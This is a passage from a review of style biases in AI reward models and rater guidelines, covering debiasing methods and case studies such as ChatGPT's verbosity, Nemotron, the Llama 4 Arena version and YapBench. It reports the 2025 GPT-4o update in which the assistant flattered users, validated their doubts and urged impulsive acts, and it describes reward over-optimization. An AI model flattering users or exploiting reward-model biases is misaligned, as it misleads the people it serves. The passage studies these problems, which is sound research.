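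Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The benefit was concentrated in two features, as the changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
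|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The correction made the models choose answers with each of the five features less often, but it clearly brought them closer to people only on vagueness and jargon. On structure, the models had matched people before the correction, and disagreement then rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The increase could be due to chance, but overcorrection is also plausible. The structured answer always loses in the new pairs, so a model can't learn from them when a list is useful.

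These pairs are equivalent to the judgements of a rater who follows a strict rule against the feature. A human rater with the same rule could make an exception for a packing list, but the engineer would have to anticipate such exceptions and generate pairs for them.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a version that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. The retrained version chose bold text less often (77.5%, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

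#### Editing a finished reward model

Several methods from 2026 correct a reward model without retraining it. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for example, long correct answers from short ones. For each new answer, the method removes the part of the activation along that direction before the model computes its score.

The length correction narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers, whether a model was biased toward long answers or short ones. On a broad test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. The researchers describe both as no worse than the original, but their threshold allowed a loss of up to five points. In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, and the length correction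 raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

As a side effect of the correction for hedging, the reward models tended to prefer a direct answer when they had identified the right one and a hedged answer when they hadn't. At full strength, the separate correction for confidence labels doubled one model's correlation between confidence and correctness but cut another's from 0.27 to 0.10. At half strength, it improved the second model's correlation as well. This approach did not work well for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

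*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that finds individual neurons in a reward model whose activity rises or falls with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. CIRM then fixes each of these neurons at its typical value, so that differences in style between two answers no longer affect the neuron. It changes less than 2% of the model's neurons.

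The researchers compared CIRM with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount for every character. The table shows how often two reward models identified the better answer when it was the longer of the two and when it was the shorter.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX | Penalty per character | 93.5% | 85.1% |
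| FsfairX | CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM | Penalty per character | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| GRM | CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% |

CIRM avoids the trade-off between performance on longer answers and on shorter ones, as Shinoda and colleagues stress, but mainly because it changes very little. FsfairX was the model with a length bias to correct, and CIRM left that bias almost unchanged. The crude penalty lost 1.7 points on longer answers but gained 7.2 on shorter ones, and it also did better overall.

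Stronger corrections can go too far. One method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate. On another test, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where the better answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so a developer looking only at that number would have missed the reversal.

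Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on FsfairX's judgments. The penalty made the model's answers about a fifth shorter, while CIRM shortened them by 1%. GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's answers with its own, and preferred the CIRM version's 51.2% of the time and the penalized version's 46.9%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the penalized version led by 44% to 39.5%. Which correction worked better therefore depends on how much of GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers a developer considers bias.

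#### Choosing the correction for each dataset

To use a fixed correction, an engineer must know which bias matters. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare corrections in advance for features such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. Each correction adjusts only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. For each feature, the researchers choose the correction strength that changes scores most without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount.

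Given a new set of answers, the method finds which features the scores depend on most and combines the corrections for them. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. With a hundred examples, it made the same selection as with the full dataset 89% of the time.

The correction raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3, 18 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests that set style against quality. The better of two retraining methods gained between 4 and 5 points on each test. The correction's largest gain was on pairs built from Arena votes, where style had misled the original models into choosing the answer people preferred only 32.8% of the time. The corrected models chose it 50.8% of the time, which is roughly chance.

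Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants, using one of the reward models before and after it was edited. Average answers from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited version, and an AI judge rated the shorter answers slightly higher (4.53 versus 4.29 out of 10). For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited version gave shorter answers of about the same quality. These results are good, but they come from the reward model that had benefited most from editing, and no people judged the answers.

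### The missing comparison with better instructions

None of these studies compared its correction with giving raters better instructions. The researchers mostly started from finished datasets, and asking people to judge thousands of pairs again would have cost far more than editing a model. *ODIN* gave its student judges a written guideline that listed "Efficiency and Brevity" among the criteria, but the students only evaluated the finished assistants, so their choices weren't used in training.

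Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets in which GPT-4 was the rater. In AlpacaEval, where it gave a general preference, the preferred answers were 36% longer on average than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, where it had detailed instructions to score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, the preferred answers were only 13% longer and contained slightly fewer exclamation marks. The researchers suggest that scoring specific qualities reduced the influence of style.

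That may be right, but the prompts and the answers differed too. In Soumik's experiment, which held the answers constant, a prompt with separate scores made most AI raters favour length more strongly. The choice of criteria probably matters more than having several of them, since it is easy to confuse length with completeness or depth, but not with honesty.

A fair comparison of revised guidelines and length corrections would give two teams the same set of pairs and equal budgets. One team would have raters judge a sample again under a revised guideline, and the other would apply a length correction to the original choices. Both teams would then test their reward models on pairs in which the longer answer adds something the user needs and on pairs in which it adds only padding. A correction that treats all length alike should do well on the padding pairs but worse on the others. A reward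 model trained on the new judgments could do well on both, if the guideline was good and the raters followed it.

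## Style in released assistants

Developers seldom publish a released assistant's rater guidelines together with the data and the length of its answers before and after training. Most of what outsiders know about the style of these assistants comes from developers' explanations or from tests of the finished product.

### ChatGPT in 2022

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, it warned that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed these problems to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues", in which training can keep raising an assistant's reward model score after its answers have stopped improving.

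OpenAI didn't say how much each cause contributed. The trainers' preference explains long answers well, but it explains the reminder about being a language model less well, because the reminder adds few words and doesn't make an answer look thorough. Over-optimization may explain more of the reminder's use.

Raters may have followed their instructions. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT warned against long, rambling answers, but that version was for the final evaluations, and OpenAI had changed the instructions during the project. ChatGPT's trainers may have had the same warning, a different one or none. OpenAI says only that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection.

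Some of those differences could have affected length by themselves. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of the conversations, and could consult a model's suggestions. The sample answers for InstructGPT had been short, averaging 88 tokens for prompts from users. If the suggestions led trainers to write more, ChatGPT would have learned to give long answers by imitating the trainers, before anyone compared its answers.

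OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the ranking instructions, how often raters preferred the longer answer, and the average answer length after each stage of training. If answers were already long after the imitation stage, the likely cause would be the sample conversations, and if they grew longer later, it would be the rankings or over-optimization.

### Nemotron 70B and its tie-break rule

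NVIDIA published far more about Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, an assistant it made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the ranking guidelines, the preference data and the average length of answers before and after training.

The guidelines favoured the shorter of two tied answers. They also told raters to penalize verbosity, but as part of clarity, which came last in priority, after instruction following, correctness and formatting. Wang and colleagues based the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines on these but made formatting part of clarity.

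Two of the four printed examples favour the fuller answer. In one, both answers about photosynthesis are correct, and the preferred answer is about twice as long. The justification cites its style, formatting and "additional facts". In the other, a 50-word answer about renewable energy beats a 43-word one because of its additional information. Raters saw more examples, so the balance may have been different. But a rater who learned from these two would probably treat extra facts as a reason to prefer an answer, and so would rarely reach the tie-break.

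The tie-break also had little weight in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference, m:

penalty = −m × ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

An answer that wins on the tie-break is "slightly better" (m = 1). As in HelpSteer3-Preference, formatting alone can make an answer "better" (m = 2) or even "much better" (m = 3), so a win on formatting could count two or three times as much as a win on brevity. The researchers also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which probably included many near-ties.

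The effect on length depended on the training method:

| Version | Average answer, in characters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before training | 1,729 | – |
| Direct preference optimization, three variants | 1,497 to 1,515 | −12% to −13% |
| PPO | 1,843 | +7% |
| REINFORCE | 2,200 | +27% |

NVIDIA released the version trained with REINFORCE, which, like PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. The mean length of the released model's answers rose despite the tie-break. But direct preference optimization made answers shorter with the same human preferences, so the guidelines can't be the only cause of the increase.

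The reward model is a more likely source. The researchers trained it first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences, and finally moved its weights further in the direction that the preference training had moved them. REINFORCE was much better than PPO at maximizing the reward, so it would also have been better at exploiting any preference for length. The researchers also used scores from GPT-4 Turbo to help choose which saved version of each assistant to keep, and AI raters often favour longer answers.

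Two further comparisons give conflicting evidence about the guidelines' effect on length. With direct preference optimization, training on the ranking data produced answers averaging 1,502 characters, while training on helpfulness ratings of the same answers produced an average of 1,609. With PPO, the new reward model produced longer answers than an older one trained on the ratings (1,843 characters against 1,506). The first comparison is cleaner because the two reward models differed in more than their data. It suggests that the ranking task led to slightly shorter answers, perhaps partly because of the tie-break, although ranking two answers also differs from scoring them one at a time.

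Some of the extra length may have been useful. On a test that adjusts for length, the REINFORCE version's score rose from 38.1 to 57.6. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the additional text was meaningful, but acknowledge that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may not be able to assess such answers well. They also asked several models how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The REINFORCE version listed the letters one by one and correctly counted three. All the other models answered two, most in a single short sentence.

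To isolate the effect of the guidelines, NVIDIA would need to have comparable raters judge the same pairs again without the tie-break, and then train a second assistant in the same way. It has already published most of the other information this test requires.

### A Llama 4 version tuned for voters

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the Maverick model on April 5 and advertised that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote without guidelines. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the version Meta released to the public did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version ranked 32nd a week later.

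LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Digital Watch reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that this was a chat-optimized version and that it experimented with many versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

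In *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel raised the public model's low rank. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top. The released version had no such tuning. He added that optimizing too much for rankings like this had led Meta astray, because it didn't produce the product that people used most or rated best. His explanation is self-serving but plausible, since preferences about style differ a lot between groups of raters.

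Both versions were forms of Maverick, so the difference in style probably came from later tuning. Meta didn't describe that tuning in its announcement, and it may not have needed to train on votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the overall leaderboard, where a company can test versions under code names. If 27 versions differ only randomly in how much voters like them, the most popular will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. A company that picks that version gets a style voters like, even if it trained none of the versions on votes. None of these accounts establishes whether Meta chose the experimental version this way.

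The style features that Arena measures explain part of the model's appeal. Its rank dropped when Arena controlled for style, sentiment and emojis, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

No guideline influenced the votes, but Meta's own raters may have worked from one. Meta's announcement outlines the stages of training for the public models but doesn't describe any rater guidelines. To show what part any such guidelines played, Meta would have to publish them, along with how the two versions' training differed, how many variants it tested and its rule for choosing among them.

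### GPT-4o and users' ratings

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users have no rater training or guidelines, and their ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

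An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to a guideline. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but if the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the behaviour got worse. OpenAI's account doesn't include its rater guidelines, so it is harder to tell whether they failed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

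OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before releasing it. Its automated tests showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision, and that it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with personality block a release.

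Outsiders could judge the causes much better if OpenAI retrained the update with one change removed at a time and published how often each version flattered users. They would also need to know how much weight each reward signal had and what instructions were given to any raters whose judgments were used for the main signal.

Developers can also change a style feature without explaining the change. OpenAI's notice of another GPT-4o update, quoted by Willison (2025), lists "Fewer emojis" among the improvements. This could have come from new rater guidelines or from a line in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives an assistant before each conversation.

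### Unnecessary length in newer models

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of how much assistants write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 prompts, each paired with the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Sixty prompts, such as "help" or a row of dots, are too vague to answer and need only a brief question or acknowledgement. Another 126 can be answered with a single fact, and 118 with one line of code.

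An answer's score is the number of characters it has beyond the minimum, not counting markdown symbols. A model's overall index is the average of its median scores in the three categories, and a lower index is better. The table shows five of the 76 models.

| Model | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
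| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest YapBench index. It is closely related to the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI had called excessively verbose. OpenAI may have made later versions more concise, or the verbosity may have shown up mainly on more open-ended requests, which YapBench leaves out.

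Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. With no real trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance more than 10% of the time.

Kimi K2 came second. Its developer, Moonshot, had trained an earlier version with written rules against opening compliments and remarks about an answer's own quality. Both habits add text, so the rules may have helped. But several other models, including GLM-4.7, did better on code, and the results don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the rest of Kimi K2's training.

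Borisov and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training influence wordiness more than a model's general ability does. That seems right, since some very capable models were brief. But rater guidelines are only one part of those stages, which also include sample answers and reward models, among other things. The test has no prompts that need a detailed answer, so an assistant that was always curt would do well on it. The researchers plan to add such prompts. They also ran the models without a system prompt, so people who use the same models in an app may get longer or shorter answers.

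The published YapBench results go up to GPT-5.2, which is several releases old, though the researchers maintain a live leaderboard for newer models. A developer could learn more by running the benchmark on two versions of a model that differ only in the rater guidelines used in training, and publishing both scores with the wording of the change.

### Medical disclaimers over time

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) estimates that the share of AI answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell by 8.1 percentage points a year from 2022. By 2025 it was 0.97%. The linear fit is close (R² = 0.944), but the reported p-value of 0.028 is what a fit to four points would give, so the trend seems to be based on only four yearly averages.

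Disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were much rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where a mistake can do serious harm. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because an answer that names a dangerous drug combination may be safer than one with a general reminder to see a doctor.

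Other studies found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions included images, the share fell to 28%. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which asked models about hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60% of Claude's.

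Differences between models are unlikely to explain all of this. The X-ray study counted explicit statements that the model couldn't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. One example refers to "your child's medical team", so at least some of the questions seem to have come from a parent's point of view. An assistant might well add a disclaimer for a worried parent and leave it out of an answer to an exam-style question. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models adjusted both their disclaimers and their advice to seek care according to how urgent the question was, and that the models differed from one another.

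OpenAI's Model Spec discourages unnecessary disclaimers, but it probably doesn't explain the decline. The estimated decline starts in 2022, and OpenAI published the first draft only in May 2024. Disclaimers were also rare in answers from Grok Beta, another company's model, at 6%. Developers may have had more confidence in their models' medical answers, or reward models may have given higher scores to confident wording.

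To test whether rater guidelines affected how often assistants give medical disclaimers, researchers would need dated versions of the guidelines. Developers would also have to publish disclaimer rates on a fixed set of medical questions from just before and just after each change to the guidelines. Counting specific warnings separately from general disclaimers would show whether assistants still gave the useful warnings.

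### Letting users choose

Developers can also leave part of the choice to users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that users can tell ChatGPT how to behave through custom instructions, and it promised a choice of default personalities. It reasoned that no single default could suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Some models also have a verbosity setting.

A style setting is a sensible response to disagreement among raters, such as the split over lists and paragraphs in the Community Alignment data, because it can serve both groups.

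A setting helps only if the assistant follows it. Borisov and colleagues cite a study in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks, though newer models may do better.

Rater guidelines still matter when users can choose an assistant's style. A rater who doesn't know that the user asked for brief answers may prefer a more detailed one, and training on that preference would teach the assistant to ignore the user's setting. Raters should therefore see the setting and judge whether each answer fits it. Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, which gave raters details about the user, suggests that this could work.

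Some decisions should stay with the developer. A user who picks a warm personality is probably asking for kindness rather than false reassurance, and OpenAI says users should be able to adjust the default only as far as is safe and feasible. Users who never open the settings will still get the default. If average answer length changes after a developer revises its guidelines, outsiders will need to know whether the default also changed and how many users had chosen a different setting.
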